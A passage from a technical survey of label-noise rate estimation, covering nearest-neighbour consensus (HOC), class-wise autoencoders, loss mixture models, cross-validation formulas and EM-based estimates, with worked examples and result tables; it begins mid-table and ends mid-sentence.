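| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| MNIST, 20% symmetric | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
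| Letter, 20% symmetric | 57 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Satellite, 20% symmetric | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 45% pair | 14.5 | 18.0 | 7.5 |
| MNIST, 45% pair | 8.0 | 16.5 | 4.0 |
| Letter, 45% pair | 60 | 18 | 18 |
| Satellite, 45% pair | 11.7 | 13.2 | 13.5 |

The anchor-point estimator does far better in De Juan and colleagues' tests than in Zhang and colleagues', except on the Letter dataset. On CIFAR-10, this is likely because De Juan and colleagues trained only a linear model on features from a large pre-trained network, and such a model has much less capacity to memorise wrong labels. A good classifier may therefore improve an estimate as much as a better estimation method does.

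The estimates for Letter are less accurate than assuming no noise would have been. One probable cause is that De Juan and colleagues used the 97th percentile throughout. Each of the 26 letters makes up only about 4% of the examples, so the example chosen at that percentile may be hard to classify. The new method's large advantage on this dataset may therefore come partly from an unsuitable setting for the method it was compared with.

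At 45% pair noise, the anchor-point estimator sometimes had lower error than the new method. It had the lowest error on Satellite, a six-class set of satellite image data, and it beat the ranking version on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. It also had the lowest error on MNIST when all the methods used a simpler linear classifier.

De Juan and colleagues acknowledge two limitations of the new method. It solves at least one separate classification problem for each class, and the version with costs solves many more. With 26 letters and 20 costs, it solves 520 problems. This took up to 43 times as long as the ranking version, but still only a few minutes on 26 processors.

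The other limitation is that rare classes may not have enough examples to fill a pure group. In the tests of how the error changes with the amount of data, each group had to contain at least 1% of the second half. A class that makes up 0.5% of the data could fill at most half of such a group, and the rest would come from other classes. A smaller group would be purer, but the flip rate would be estimated from fewer labels.

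## How do estimators use the labels of similar examples?

Three independent labels per example are enough to work out the noise rate, but most datasets have only one. Estimators can use the labels of similar examples in place of the missing ones. If three animal photographs look almost alike, they probably show the same kind of animal, so their labels resemble three annotators' labels for a single photograph. These estimators don't need anchor points or accurate predicted probabilities, but they need a good measure of similarity.

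*Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhu, Song and Liu, 2021) develops the high-order consensus (HOC) estimator from this idea. The estimator compares images by their features, the numbers that a neural network computes just before its final layer. Its main condition is that every example has the same true class as its two nearest neighbours. The class can be unknown, and a class may form several clusters, such as black dogs and white dogs.

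### Counting label patterns

HOC has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of examples and find each one's two nearest neighbours within the sample.
2. Count how often each single label, each pair of labels and each triple of labels occurs among these neighbours.
3. Repeat with new samples and average the frequencies.
4. Find the transition matrix and the class shares that best reproduce these frequencies.

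With two classes, let $p$ be the share of photographs that truly show dogs, and let $\rho_{dog}$ and $\rho_{cat}$ be the flip rates. The chances that one, two or three neighbouring photographs all have the label "dog" are

$$m_1 = p(1-\rho_{dog}) + (1-p)\rho_{cat},$$
$$m_2 = p(1-\rho_{dog})^2 + (1-p)\rho_{cat}^2,$$
$$m_3 = p(1-\rho_{dog})^3 + (1-p)\rho_{cat}^3.$$

Each equation adds the probabilities of two cases: the photographs all show dogs and are labelled correctly, or they all show cats and are labelled incorrectly.

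In the earlier set of photographs, 70% show dogs and the flip rates are 10% and 40%, so the three frequencies are 75%, 61.5% and 52.95%. Someone who knows only these frequencies can recover the rest. The chances that a dog and a cat get the label "dog" are the two solutions of $x^2 - sx + q = 0$, where

$$s = \frac{m_3 - m_1 m_2}{m_2 - m_1^2} = 1.3, \qquad q = s\,m_1 - m_2 = 0.36.$$

The solutions are 0.9 and 0.4. If the correct label is the more likely one for each class, 0.9 is the value for dogs. The share of dogs is then (0.75 − 0.4) / (0.9 − 0.4) = 70%, which gives the correct noise rate of 19%.

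Small errors in the frequencies can noticeably change the estimate. Raising only the triple frequency by half a percentage point, to 53.45%, would increase the estimated noise rate from 19% to 22%. The denominator of $s$ also shrinks as the labels become less informative, and it reaches zero when the flip rates add to one.

With ten classes, there are 10 single labels, 100 pairs and 1,000 triples to count. HOC then uses gradient descent to look for the best fit, while keeping every row of the matrix a valid set of probabilities. Zhu and colleagues averaged the counts over 50 samples of 15,000 images in their training experiments on CIFAR.

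They prove that the equations have only one solution for $T$, the true matrix, if

- every example shares its true class with its two nearest neighbours,
- no row of the matrix is a linear combination of the others,
- the correct label is more likely than any particular wrong one, and
- the frequencies are known exactly.

The equations also assume that the noise is class-conditional and that neighbours' label errors are independent. The proof extends the two-class calculation to $K$ classes. Every row of the matrix must solve the same system of quadratic equations, and only $K$ different solutions can serve as rows.

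HOC uses far more of the data than an anchor-point estimator. Zhu and colleagues prove that if each class's mislabelled examples are spread evenly over the other classes, and some further conditions hold, HOC's estimation error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the size of the whole dataset. In their tests with symmetric noise on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, HOC estimated the matrix more accurately than T-Revision.

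### When neighbours belong to different classes

If two equally common classes both have a flip rate $e$, two neighbours of the same true class have different labels when exactly one of the labels is wrong, which happens with probability $2e(1-e)$. At a flip rate of 20%, their labels differ 32% of the time. Solving $2e(1-e) = 0.32$ gives a flip rate of 20%, or 80% if the classes are swapped.

HOC models how often the neighbours' own labels are wrong, which avoids the error a simple vote would make. If a vote counted an example as mislabelled whenever both neighbours had the other label, it would flag 16% of the examples, and one in five of those flags would be false.

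Now suppose that 12% of neighbouring pairs cross a class border. The labels in these pairs disagree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 68% of the time. Overall disagreement rises to 0.88 × 32% + 0.12 × 68% = 36.3%, which raises the estimated flip rate to about 24%. Even if every label were correct, the estimator would again count class overlap as label noise and give a flip rate of about 6%.

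Zhu and colleagues also consider this weaker form of their condition, in which a neighbour sometimes belongs to another class. They expect the estimate to fall between the true matrix and the matrix that describes a neighbour's label. Here, a neighbour's label differs from the example's true class 27.2% of the time (0.88 × 20% + 0.12 × 80%), and the estimate of 24% lies between that figure and the true noise rate of 20%.

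They measured how often the condition holds by training networks on CIFAR until the networks had fitted nearly all the labels. The table shows the share of examples whose two nearest neighbours both shared their true class, in samples of 5,000 images.

| Labels used to train the network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.99% | 99.88% |
| 20% instance-dependent noise | 87.88% | 82.82% |
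| 40% instance-dependent noise | 78.15% | 64.88% |

The first row is too optimistic as a guide to practice because those networks had already learned the true classes of the same images, which a user with noisy labels can't arrange. Searching all 50,000 images instead of 5,000 raised the lowest figure only slightly, from 64.88% to 68.31%.

The table counts triples, and a triple fails if either neighbour belongs to another class. A failure rate of 12% therefore means that between 6% and 12% of pairs contain examples from different classes. In the two-class example, the estimate would then be between 22% and 24%.

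### When neighbours share their mistakes

Like estimates from repeated labels, HOC relies on errors being independent. But annotators who mistake one husky for a wolf will probably mistake similar huskies for wolves too, and the estimator then counts the matching labels as evidence that they are correct.

A dataset of photographs might have two equally common classes and a noise rate of 20%. Half of the errors are in groups of similar photographs that all have the wrong label, and these groups make up 10% of the dataset. The other half are scattered at random over the remaining photographs. Neighbouring photographs then have different labels only 17.8% of the time, which gives an estimated noise rate of about 10%. The estimate leaves out the errors in the groups because neighbours there have the same wrong label.

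*The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and DNN* (2018) reports a related weakness in classifiers that predict a label from an example's nearest neighbours. These classifiers resist randomly spread noise but not noise concentrated in one area. The paper also finds that the output probabilities of an image network resemble the mix of labels among an image's nearest neighbours. Estimators based on predicted probabilities may therefore also miss concentrated noise.

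Training can produce false agreement even when the original errors were independent. A network that has memorised a cat with the label "dog" may place it among dogs that are also labelled "dog". The cat and a neighbouring dog belong to different classes, but their matching labels lower the estimate, whereas the pairs in the previous example raised it. The networks used for the table above had memorised nearly all their labels, so the table shows how often the condition failed, but not whether the estimate would be too high or too low.

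Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, show how large this effect can be. They fine-tuned an image network on CIFAR-10 and measured the share of examples for which most of the ten nearest neighbours had a different label. With 20.3% symmetric noise, this share fell from 22.3% after two passes through the data to 8.8% after 40. On the noisiest human labels, of which 39.4% were wrong, it fell from 45.0% to 9.0%.

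The vote can also greatly overestimate the noise rate. With 58.4% symmetric noise, its estimate was 84.9% after two passes. At this noise level, most of a correctly labelled example's neighbours will often have wrong labels, so the vote flags the example too. Even if every example's neighbours all shared its true class, the vote would flag about 83% of the dataset. HOC would avoid this error because its equations account for wrong labels among the neighbours, but features that have adapted to the noise would still distort its estimate.

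One remedy is to take the features from a network trained on other data and leave that network unchanged. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the examples' positions in feature space then stay the same however many labels are wrong. This prevents memorisation from creating false agreement, but it doesn't help when similar photographs misled the annotators in the same way.

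### Estimating the noise region by region

HOC can also help with instance-dependent noise if nearby examples have the same transition matrix. Zhu and colleagues applied it separately to small regions of the data. They used 300 regions for CIFAR-10, each containing an image and its 250 nearest neighbours, and five regions of 10,000 images each for CIFAR-100.

Zhu and colleagues tested the matrices by using them for forward correction. On CIFAR-10 with 60% instance-dependent noise, accuracy was 70.67% with one matrix for the whole dataset and 77.40% with regional matrices. At 20% noise, the gain was only 0.3 points. On CIFAR-100, the regional matrices did worse at every noise level. At 60% noise, their accuracy was 49.84%, compared with 52.96% for the single matrix. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the size of the matrix, which has 10,000 entries for 100 classes, as many as there are images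 in a region.

A smaller region is more likely to have a single transition matrix, but it may contain too few examples of some classes to estimate their rows. Zhu and colleagues fill in those rows from the matrix for the whole dataset. Smaller regions also don't help where every example in a group has the same wrong label, since there is no disagreement to indicate an error.

### Text and tables

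Neighbours are less reliable when the features are poor. Zhu, Wang and Liu (2022) studied this problem for text and tables of measurements in *Beyond Images*. The original method weights every feature equally, so features unrelated to the class can determine which examples count as similar. In text, for instance, the features may partly reflect common words such as "the" and "is".

They illustrate this with an example that has the feature values (0.8, 1, 0.7). A candidate neighbour from class 1 has the values (1, 0, 1), and one from class 2 has (0, 1, 0). HOC measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two lists of features. With equal weights, the class 1 neighbour is more similar, at 0.73 against 0.69. If the third feature is mostly irrelevant and gets a weight of 0.1, the class 2 neighbour is more similar, at 0.77 against 0.64.

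Their extension first transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated. It then weights each feature by its mutual information with the label, a measure of how much the feature reveals about the label, and runs HOC with the weighted similarities.

The weights have to come from noisy labels. With two classes and class-conditional noise, though, the noise shrinks one version of the measure by the same factor, $1-\rho_1-\rho_2$, for every feature, where $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the flip rates. The ranking of the features therefore stays the same as long as the flip rates add up to less than one. For the standard version of mutual information, Zhu and colleagues prove this only for pairs of features that differ by more than a certain amount.

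They tested the extension on four text datasets with injected noise: news articles on four topics (AG's News), encyclopedia entries in 14 categories (DBpedia), reviews with one to five stars (Yelp-5), and comments marked as toxic or not (Jigsaw). The table shows the matrix error (defined in the previous section) in percentage points for the lowest and highest noise levels.

| Dataset | Average flip rate | Original HOC | Weighted HOC |
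|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 18% | 13.3 | 8.4 |
| AG's News | 54% | 6.8 | 4.2 |
| DBpedia | 31% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| DBpedia | 71% | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| Yelp-5 | 20% | 40.9 | 37.2 |
| Yelp-5 | 57% | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| Jigsaw | 11% | 14.3 | 10.0 |
| Jigsaw | 40% | 4.8 | 1.0 |

Weighting reduced the error in every case, but some estimates remained poor. At the lower noise level, the weighted estimate for Jigsaw was barely better than assuming no noise, and the one for Yelp-5 was much worse.

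Zhu and colleagues suspect that the original labels of some datasets, such as Yelp-5, already contained errors. That would also explain why the estimation error was often smaller at higher noise levels. With two classes and 20% original noise, injecting another 10% gives a true noise rate of 26%, so a perfect estimate would seem 16 points too high compared with the injected rate. Injecting 40% gives 44%, a gap of only four points. Ambiguity could have the same effect, since a three-star review and a four-star review may read almost alike.

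The results on seven tabular datasets were less consistent. The weighted versions did better on average, but removing the correlations between features did not clearly help. On the Banana dataset, which has only two features, all four versions had at least 1.8 times the error of the original HOC when both flip rates were 40%.

### Calibrating on known noise

XMix, a training method Li and colleagues published in July 2026, uses a simpler estimate based on ten neighbours. For each example, it finds the neighbours with DINOv2 features and calculates the share of labels that match the example's own, counting the example itself as one match. It then averages the share that does not match over the dataset to get a first estimate of the share of wrong labels.

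This first estimate is too high because it assumes that the example's own label is correct. With ten classes and 20% of labels wrong under symmetric noise, two examples of the same class have matching labels 64.4% of the time. The average share of matches across ten similar examples and the example itself is (10 × 0.644 + 1) / 11 = 67.7%, so the first estimate is 32% instead of 20%.

To correct it, Li and colleagues inject several known amounts of noise into CIFAR-10, measure the share of matches each time, and fit a quadratic curve that converts that share into a noise level. They then use the same curve for other datasets.

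The curve also corrects for neighbours that belong to different classes, but only at the rate found in CIFAR-10. On a dataset whose classes are harder to tell apart, more neighbours will disagree even when every label is correct, so the estimate will tend to be too high. Li and colleagues warn against treating the estimate as a precise noise rate. They need it only to place a dataset's noise in a category, such as low, moderate, high or extreme, because the training methods they build on depend much more on the category than on the exact number.

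XMix applies the same procedure separately to each group of examples that share a noisy label, so its estimates are closer to inverse flip rates than to the flip rates that loss correction needs.

### Comparing an example with whole classes

Marks, Griffin and Corso (2024), in *Class-Wise Autoencoders Measure Classification Difficulty and Detect Label Mistakes*, compare each example with entire classes instead of individual neighbours. They train one autoencoder for each label, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder best reconstructs inputs like those it was trained on, so the one for "dog" should reconstruct dogs better than cats. The inputs are features from a large pre-trained image model, and training takes seconds.

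For each example, the method calculates three reconstruction errors:

- $\Delta_{label}$, the error of the autoencoder for the example's own label,
- $\Delta_{best}$, the lowest error of any autoencoder, and
- $\Delta_{rand}$, the average error of the autoencoders for the other labels.

Dividing the first two by the third and averaging over the dataset gives

$$\chi_0 = \text{mean}\left(\frac{\Delta_{label}}{\Delta_{rand}}\right), \qquad \chi_{rand} = \text{mean}\left(\frac{\Delta_{best}}{\Delta_{rand}}\right).$$

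If an example's label is correct, its own autoencoder should be the best one, so the first ratio should average $\chi_{rand}$. If the label is wrong, its autoencoder should do no better than that of a random other class, and the ratio should average one. With a noise rate of $\eta$, this means

$$\chi_0 \approx (1-\eta)\chi_{rand} + \eta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \eta \approx \frac{\chi_0 - \chi_{rand}}{1-\chi_{rand}}.$$

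If $\chi_{rand}$ is 0.60 and $\chi_0$ is 0.68, for example, the estimated noise rate is 0.08 / 0.40 = 20%.

The derivation assumes that the noise is low and symmetric. When noise is low, each autoencoder still learns mainly from the right class. When it is symmetric, the autoencoder for a wrong label performs about as well as a random one. Human errors are often not symmetric. If annotators label trucks as automobiles, the automobile autoencoder will reconstruct those trucks fairly well. Suppose the ratio for wrong labels is 0.8 instead of one. With 20% noise, $\chi_0$ is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the estimate is only 10%.

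Ambiguous examples, by contrast, raise the estimate. When another class's autoencoder reconstructs a correctly labelled example better than its own class's does, $\Delta_{label}$ exceeds $\Delta_{best}$ and the estimate rises. Marks and colleagues accept this because they define noise to include uncertainty about the class as well as wrong labels. Their figure is therefore not directly comparable with a noise rate that counts only wrong labels.

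## How do estimators use training losses and cross-validation?

Small-loss selection requires a noise rate to decide how many examples to keep. The methods in this section instead estimate the noise rate from the losses. Neural networks fit correct labels before wrong ones, so mislabelled examples have higher losses for part of training.

The log loss makes this difference large. If a network gives a photograph of a dog a 90% chance of being a dog and a 2% chance of being a cat, the loss is 0.11 for the label "dog" and 3.9 for the label "cat". Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, redrew 50% of the labels in CIFAR-10 at random and trained a network on the result. After ten passes through the data, the distribution of losses distinguished correct labels from wrong ones, though not perfectly.

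### Fitting two curves to the losses

A mixture model treats the losses as coming from two overlapping groups, one with low losses and one with high losses. If $\lambda$ is the share of examples in the high-loss group, the distribution of losses is

$$p(\ell) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{low}(\ell) + \lambda\,p_{high}(\ell).$$

An algorithm called expectation–maximisation (EM) finds the two curves and $\lambda$ by repeating two steps:

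1. For each example $i$, use the current curves to calculate the probability that it belongs to the high-loss group, $\gamma_i = \lambda\,p_{high}(\ell_i) / p(\ell_i)$.
2. Refit both curves, weighting each example by these probabilities, and set $\lambda$ to the average of the $\gamma_i$.

The estimated noise rate is this average over all $N$ examples,

$$\hat{\eta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma_i.$$

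Suppose that, of 1,000 examples, 700 have a 1% chance of belonging to the high-loss group, 100 have a 40% chance and 200 have a 95% chance. The estimated noise rate is (7 + 40 + 190) / 1,000 = 23.7%. Counting only the examples above 50% would give 20%, because it would ignore the 100 examples with a 40% chance.

Many methods, including DivideMix and, more recently, *Mitigating Noisy Supervision Using Synthetic Samples with Soft Labels* (2024), fit one bell curve to the losses of correct labels and another to the losses of incorrect ones. But the losses of correct labels bunch up near zero with a long tail of higher values, which a symmetric curve fits badly. Arazo and colleagues therefore rescale the losses to lie between 0 and 1 and use beta distributions, which can be lopsided. *Towards Robustness to Label Noise in Text Classification via Noise Modeling* (2021) also uses beta distributions,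 for text.

On CIFAR-10 with 80% noise, the beta curves improved Arazo and colleagues' detection of wrong labels by about five points, measured as the chance that a random wrong label is ranked as more suspicious than a random correct one. Better detection does not guarantee a better estimate of the noise rate, because this measure depends only on the ranking of the examples, while the estimate also depends on the size of the probabilities.

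### Hard examples and memorised errors

The mixture model estimates how many examples have high losses, but a wrong label is only one possible reason for a high loss. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 photographs have wrong labels, and another 150 have correct labels but are so blurred that the network fits them poorly. If the mixture model puts all 250 in the high-loss group, it estimates a noise rate of 25% instead of the true 10%.

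Memorised errors have the opposite effect. If there are no blurred photographs and the network has already memorised 60 of the 100 wrong labels, only 40 still have high losses, and the estimate falls to 4%. It therefore depends on when the user measures the losses, because many correct labels still have high losses before the network has learned much, and the wrong labels eventually have low losses too.

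The model can also estimate a noise rate above zero for a clean dataset. Even when every label is correct, the losses have a long tail, and the second curve usually fits that tail.

How well the groups separate depends on the type of noise. *Two-Phase Learning for Overcoming Noisy Labels* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compared the losses of right and wrong labels when a network had fitted half of its training labels. The two groups were clearly separate on CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise. They overlapped closely with 40% pair noise, and also on Food-101N, whose errors are real. If every mislabelled truck has the label "automobile", the network can learn this mistake as a pattern, whereas it has to memorise random labels one by one.

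Arazo and colleagues ran into a similar problem on Clothing1M, where the wrong label often names a garment that looks like the right one. Their network, pretrained on other images, fit many of the wrong labels after a single pass through the data. They attribute this to the pattern in the errors and the small learning rate. This leaves little time to measure the losses before memorisation begins.

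Song and colleagues use the mixture estimate to decide when to stop training on all the data. Their method, MORPH, counts an example as memorised if its label matches the most common of the network's last ten predictions for it. Once the number of memorised examples reaches the estimated number of correct labels, MORPH continues with those examples only, adding and removing some as training goes on. When they shifted the estimate up or down by ten points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 40% noise, the final classifier was worse in all four settings, which suggests that the estimates were at least in a useful range.

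### Comparing early and late losses

In *Learning from Noisy Labels via Dynamic Loss Thresholding*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2021) use memorisation instead of trying to avoid it. They record each example's loss after 30 passes through the data and again after 300, when the network has fitted nearly all the labels. A correct label has a low loss both times, while a wrong label's loss falls from high to low. They fit two bell curves to the falls in loss and estimate the noise rate by counting the examples that are more likely to belong to the group with large falls.

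The table shows their estimates for symmetric noise.

| Stated noise rate | Estimate, CIFAR-10 | Estimate, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21.6% | 25.3% |
| 30% | 31.8% | 31.5% |
| 40% | 40.9% | 39.8% |
| 50% | 49.5% | 47.8% |
| 60% | 59.1% | 56.6% |

The CIFAR-10 estimates are within two points of the stated noise rates, but those rates may not be the share of wrong labels. Yang and colleagues drew the new labels from all the classes, including the true one, so some redrawn labels were still correct. If the stated rate is the share of redrawn labels, only 18% to 54% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, and every estimate in that column is about four to five points too high. The distinction hardly matters for CIFAR-100, because a label drawn from 100 classes is rarely the true one.

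A hard but correctly labelled example could still be mistaken for a mislabelled one, since its loss may also start high and end low. To test this, Yang and colleagues created hard examples by erasing, cropping or distorting images, or by adding small disturbances designed to mislead a trained network. They added as many of these as there were clean originals. The hard examples had losses that followed those of the ordinary clean ones, and the method assigned the hard examples to the clean group.

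This is encouraging, but a cropped picture of a truck usually still looks more like a truck than anything else. The test provides less evidence about images that resemble another class, such as the close-ups of muffins and dogs that Yang and colleagues use to illustrate the problem.

The method also needs the network to memorise the wrong labels by the end of training. Techniques that prevent memorisation, though otherwise useful with noisy labels, would keep the late losses high and make the two groups harder to separate.

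### Cross-validation

Cross-validation measures errors on examples that the network has not seen. The user splits the noisy dataset in half, trains a network on one half and checks how often its predictions match the labels in the other half. They match less often when more of the labels are wrong.

*Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (2019) gives a formula for this link. It assumes that a network trained on noisy labels reproduces the noise, so that its predictions for new examples have the same transition matrix as the labels. A prediction then matches a label if both are correct or if both contain the same mistake. With $K$ classes and symmetric noise at a rate $\varepsilon$, the expected accuracy on the noisy labels is

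$$A = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{K-1}.$$

With ten classes and 40% noise, this is 0.36 + 0.16 / 9 = 37.8%. Solving for the noise rate gives

$$\varepsilon = \frac{K-1}{K}\left(1 - \sqrt{\frac{KA-1}{K-1}}\right),$$

which turns an accuracy of 37.8% back into 40%. With two classes, the accuracy is $1 - 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, which is also the chance that two neighbours of the same class have matching labels in HOC. The network's prediction in effect serves as a second noisy label.

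The formula fails if the network is more accurate than its labels. For example, if the network learns to recognise the true classes perfectly despite 40% label noise, it matches 60% of the labels, and the formula gives a noise rate of about 23%.

Arazo and colleagues' results show that both cases occur. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and measured its accuracy on images with clean labels. If the network reproduces the noise, this accuracy should equal the share of correct labels in the training data.

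| Labels redrawn | Correct training labels | Accuracy at the end of training | Best accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 81.8% | 89.7% |
| 50% | 55% | 55.9% | 84.8% |
| 80% | 28% | 25.3% | 67.8% |

The assumption holds very well at the end of training, but at its best point the same network makes far fewer mistakes than its labels contain. In the middle row, 45% of the labels are wrong. If the networks' mistakes are spread evenly over the classes, the formula would return about 45% for the final network but only about 32% for the best one. Users who stop training early, as they normally should with noisy labels, would therefore underestimate the noise.

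Ordinary mistakes, by contrast, raise the estimate. Without injected noise, Arazo and colleagues' network reached 94.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 75.9% on CIFAR-100. The formula would give noise rates of 2.7% and 12.9%, although the network made most of its mistakes because the images are hard to classify. Training on half the data would lower the accuracy and raise these estimates further.

The user also has to know the pattern of the noise. With pair noise, the expected accuracy is $(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$, which is 52% when the noise rate $\varepsilon$ is 40%. Someone who put 52% into the symmetric formula for ten classes would estimate a noise rate of 29%.

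Song and colleagues compared cross-validation with the mixture model in an appendix to their paper on MORPH. Both methods came close to the true noise rate on CIFAR-10 but were less accurate on harder datasets, where the mixture model was clearly better. A likely reason is that cross-validation counts every ordinary mistake on a held-out example as a sign of noise. The mixture model uses losses on the training examples themselves, which a network can fit more easily.

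### Learning the link from corrupted datasets

Instead of deriving a formula, one can learn from other datasets how the losses change with the noise rate, much as XMix does with the labels of neighbours. Li and Tarroni (2023), in *Sample selection with noise rate estimation in noise learning*, do this for medical images, using five other medical datasets:

1. Corrupt some of the labels in these datasets at known rates.
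2. Train an ordinary network on each corrupted dataset and record the losses of all its examples.
3. Divide the range of losses into 1,000 intervals and calculate the share of examples in each.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the noise rate from these shares, the number of examples and the number of classes.

For a new dataset, the user trains the same kind of network, calculates the same quantities and puts them into the regression. This method requires no assumption about the shape of the two groups of losses. It can also allow for hard examples, as long as they are about as common in the new dataset as in the other five.

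The regression has 1,003 coefficients, including a constant, and each training run gives only one data point relating the losses to the noise rate. Testing ten noise rates on five datasets would give 50 data points, which many sets of coefficients would fit perfectly. Some of those sets would predict badly for a sixth dataset. The formula also uses the dataset's size directly, so the estimate could be far off for a dataset much larger than the other five.

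Li and Tarroni corrupt labels at random, but doctors are more likely to mislabel scans that are hard to read. Such errors may produce lower losses than random ones, which would make the regression underestimate the noise rate.

Li and Tarroni use the estimated noise rate to decide how many of the highest-loss examples to discard. They discard slightly fewer than the estimated number of mislabelled examples, because ranking by loss is imperfect and they want to keep more correct labels. In Han and colleagues' test on MNIST, by contrast, discarding a somewhat larger share than the true noise rate worked best. Medical datasets are often small, however, so losing correct labels may do more harm there.

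### Averaging errors over random subsets

*Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* (Liu, Jin and Han, 2026) uses cross-validation to find wrong labels. It draws many random subsets, including each example with a fixed probability $q$, and measures the cross-validation error within each subset. Each example's score is the average error of the subsets that contain it.

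A subset that contains a given wrong label is slightly noisier, on average, than one that contains a given correct label. With $N$ examples, the difference in the average noise rate is about

$$\frac{1-q}{(N-1)q+1}.$$

For 1,000 examples and $q$ = 0.4, this is 0.15 percentage points. Random variation between subsets hides such a small difference unless there are very many subsets. Liu and colleagues use one to two million in their illustrations. They prove that, with enough subsets, the average noise rates form two separate bell curves, one for correct labels and one for wrong ones. Arazo and colleagues, by contrast, choose the shape of their two curves because it fits the losses well.

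The method uses a subset's cross-validation error in place of its noise rate, which nobody can observe. Liu and colleagues show that the two are approximately proportional in large samples, assuming that more noise always leads to more errors. The method doesn't require the exact relationship. It places a cut-off halfway between the average scores of the examples above and below it, and treats the examples above the cut-off as mislabelled. For smaller datasets, it removes only the higher-scoring half of these examples, then repeats the procedure until the cross-validation error stops falling.

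Liu and colleagues designed the method to clean datasets, but the share of examples it removes also implies a noise rate. In their simplest simulation, with two bell-shaped classes and 20% noise, it removed 94% of the wrong labels and 7% of the correct ones. It therefore removed about a quarter of the data, which would overestimate the noise rate by four to five points. In a simulation where one class lay on both sides of the other, it removed about 21% of the data when only 10% of the labels were wrong.

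Hard examples probably explain part of this excess. Adding a correctly labelled but ambiguous example to a subset also tends to raise the cross-validation error, without raising the noise rate. The proof that noise rates form two groups does not rule this out, because it concerns the labels, not the difficulty of the examples.

Computation is the other obstacle. The difference between the two groups is inversely proportional to the number of examples. Going by the variances in Liu and colleagues' theorem, a dataset 50 times as large therefore needs about 50 times as many subsets, each 50 times as large, to keep the groups equally distinct. That much computation may be acceptable for simple classifiers but not for training large networks from scratch.

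### Estimating the rate during training

Garg and colleagues make the noise rate a parameter of the model and update it throughout training. They describe the dataset as the result of a random process. Each image $x$ has a clean label $y$, which a first classifier tries to predict. With probability $1-\varepsilon$, the noisy label is a copy of the clean one. With probability $\varepsilon$, it comes from a second classifier, which learns what mistakes are likely for that particular image. The probability of the noisy label $j$ is therefore

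$$P(\tilde{Y}=j \mid x, y) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbf{1}(j=y) + \varepsilon\, f_j(x),$$

where $\mathbf{1}(j=y)$ is one if $j$ is the clean label and zero otherwise, and $f_j(x)$ is the probability that the second classifier gives to $j$. Because this probability depends on the image, the model allows for instance-dependent noise.

Garg and colleagues treat $\varepsilon$ as the noise rate. The two are equal only if the second classifier never returns the clean label. Otherwise $\varepsilon$ exceeds the share of wrong labels, just as the share of redrawn labels can under symmetric noise.

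Training starts with a warm-up on the noisy labels. After that, the method repeats three steps for each small batch of examples:

1. Rank the examples by loss, or by another measure of suspicion, and treat the best share $1-\varepsilon$ as correctly labelled.
2. Estimate the probability of each possible clean label, given the image and its noisy label. This is the expectation step of EM.
3. Update both classifiers and $\varepsilon$ so that the model explains the noisy labels better, while keeping the first classifier close to the labels selected in step 1. This is the maximisation step.

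Step 1 is needed because the noisy labels alone do not determine the noise rate, so EM could settle on any of several solutions. Trusting the labels with low losses favours one of these solutions. The estimate therefore relies on the same assumption as small-loss selection, that labels with low losses are correct, which is less reliable when errors follow a pattern.

The method takes its first classifier and the ranking from an existing training method. Garg and colleagues tested it with four such training methods on CIFAR-100 with injected instance-dependent noise. The table shows the final estimates.

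| Training method | True rate 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivideMix | 18% | 34% | 47% | 53% |
| C2D | 19% | 33% | 38% | 52% |
| CC | 21% | 34% | 41% | 54% |
| InstanceGM | 23% | 37% | 42% | 47% |

All 16 estimates are within seven percentage points of the true rate, which is a good result for 100 classes and a type of noise that most estimators do not model. Twelve are too high, possibly because of hard examples or because the second classifier sometimes returns the clean label. The estimates also vary with the training method, from 38% to 47% when the true rate is 40%. Estimating the rate lengthened training modestly with DivideMix, from 7.2 to 8.5 hours on a graphics processor.

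The procedure is circular because the estimate determines which labels the classifier learns from, and the classifier determines the next estimate. A wrong estimate can therefore persist. Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and another 100 are correct but belong to hard examples. If the estimate is 30%, the classifier learns from only the 700 easiest examples. It never learns the hard ones, so their losses stay high and the estimate remains at 30%. If the estimate is the correct 20%, the classifier also learns from the hard examples, their losses fall, and the estimate remains at 20%.

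Garg and colleagues found that the starting estimate of the noise rate made little difference when they used DivideMix on CIFAR-100 with 50% noise. Estimates that started at 0.1%, 10% and 90% ended at 52%, 53% and 52%, and the accuracy of the classifiers differed by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that the value is correct, because all the runs used the same training method and the same kind of warm-up, and would share any bias that these introduce. At 40% noise, DivideMix overestimated the rate by seven points, and a different starting value might well have led to the same figure. Comparing estimates from several training methods would be a stricter check, although at 30% noise all four estimates were too high.

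## How is the true noise rate of a real dataset established?

Several estimators can agree on a noise rate and all be wrong, so judging them requires a reference rate that does not rest on the same assumptions. Researchers who inject noise into a dataset know the rate because they chose it. For real errors, they can have people check a sample of the labels, have several annotators label each example, or build a dataset from examples that have already been checked.

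### Checking a random sample

Suppose checkers examine 400 randomly chosen labels and find 40 wrong. The estimated noise rate is 10%, and its 95% confidence interval is

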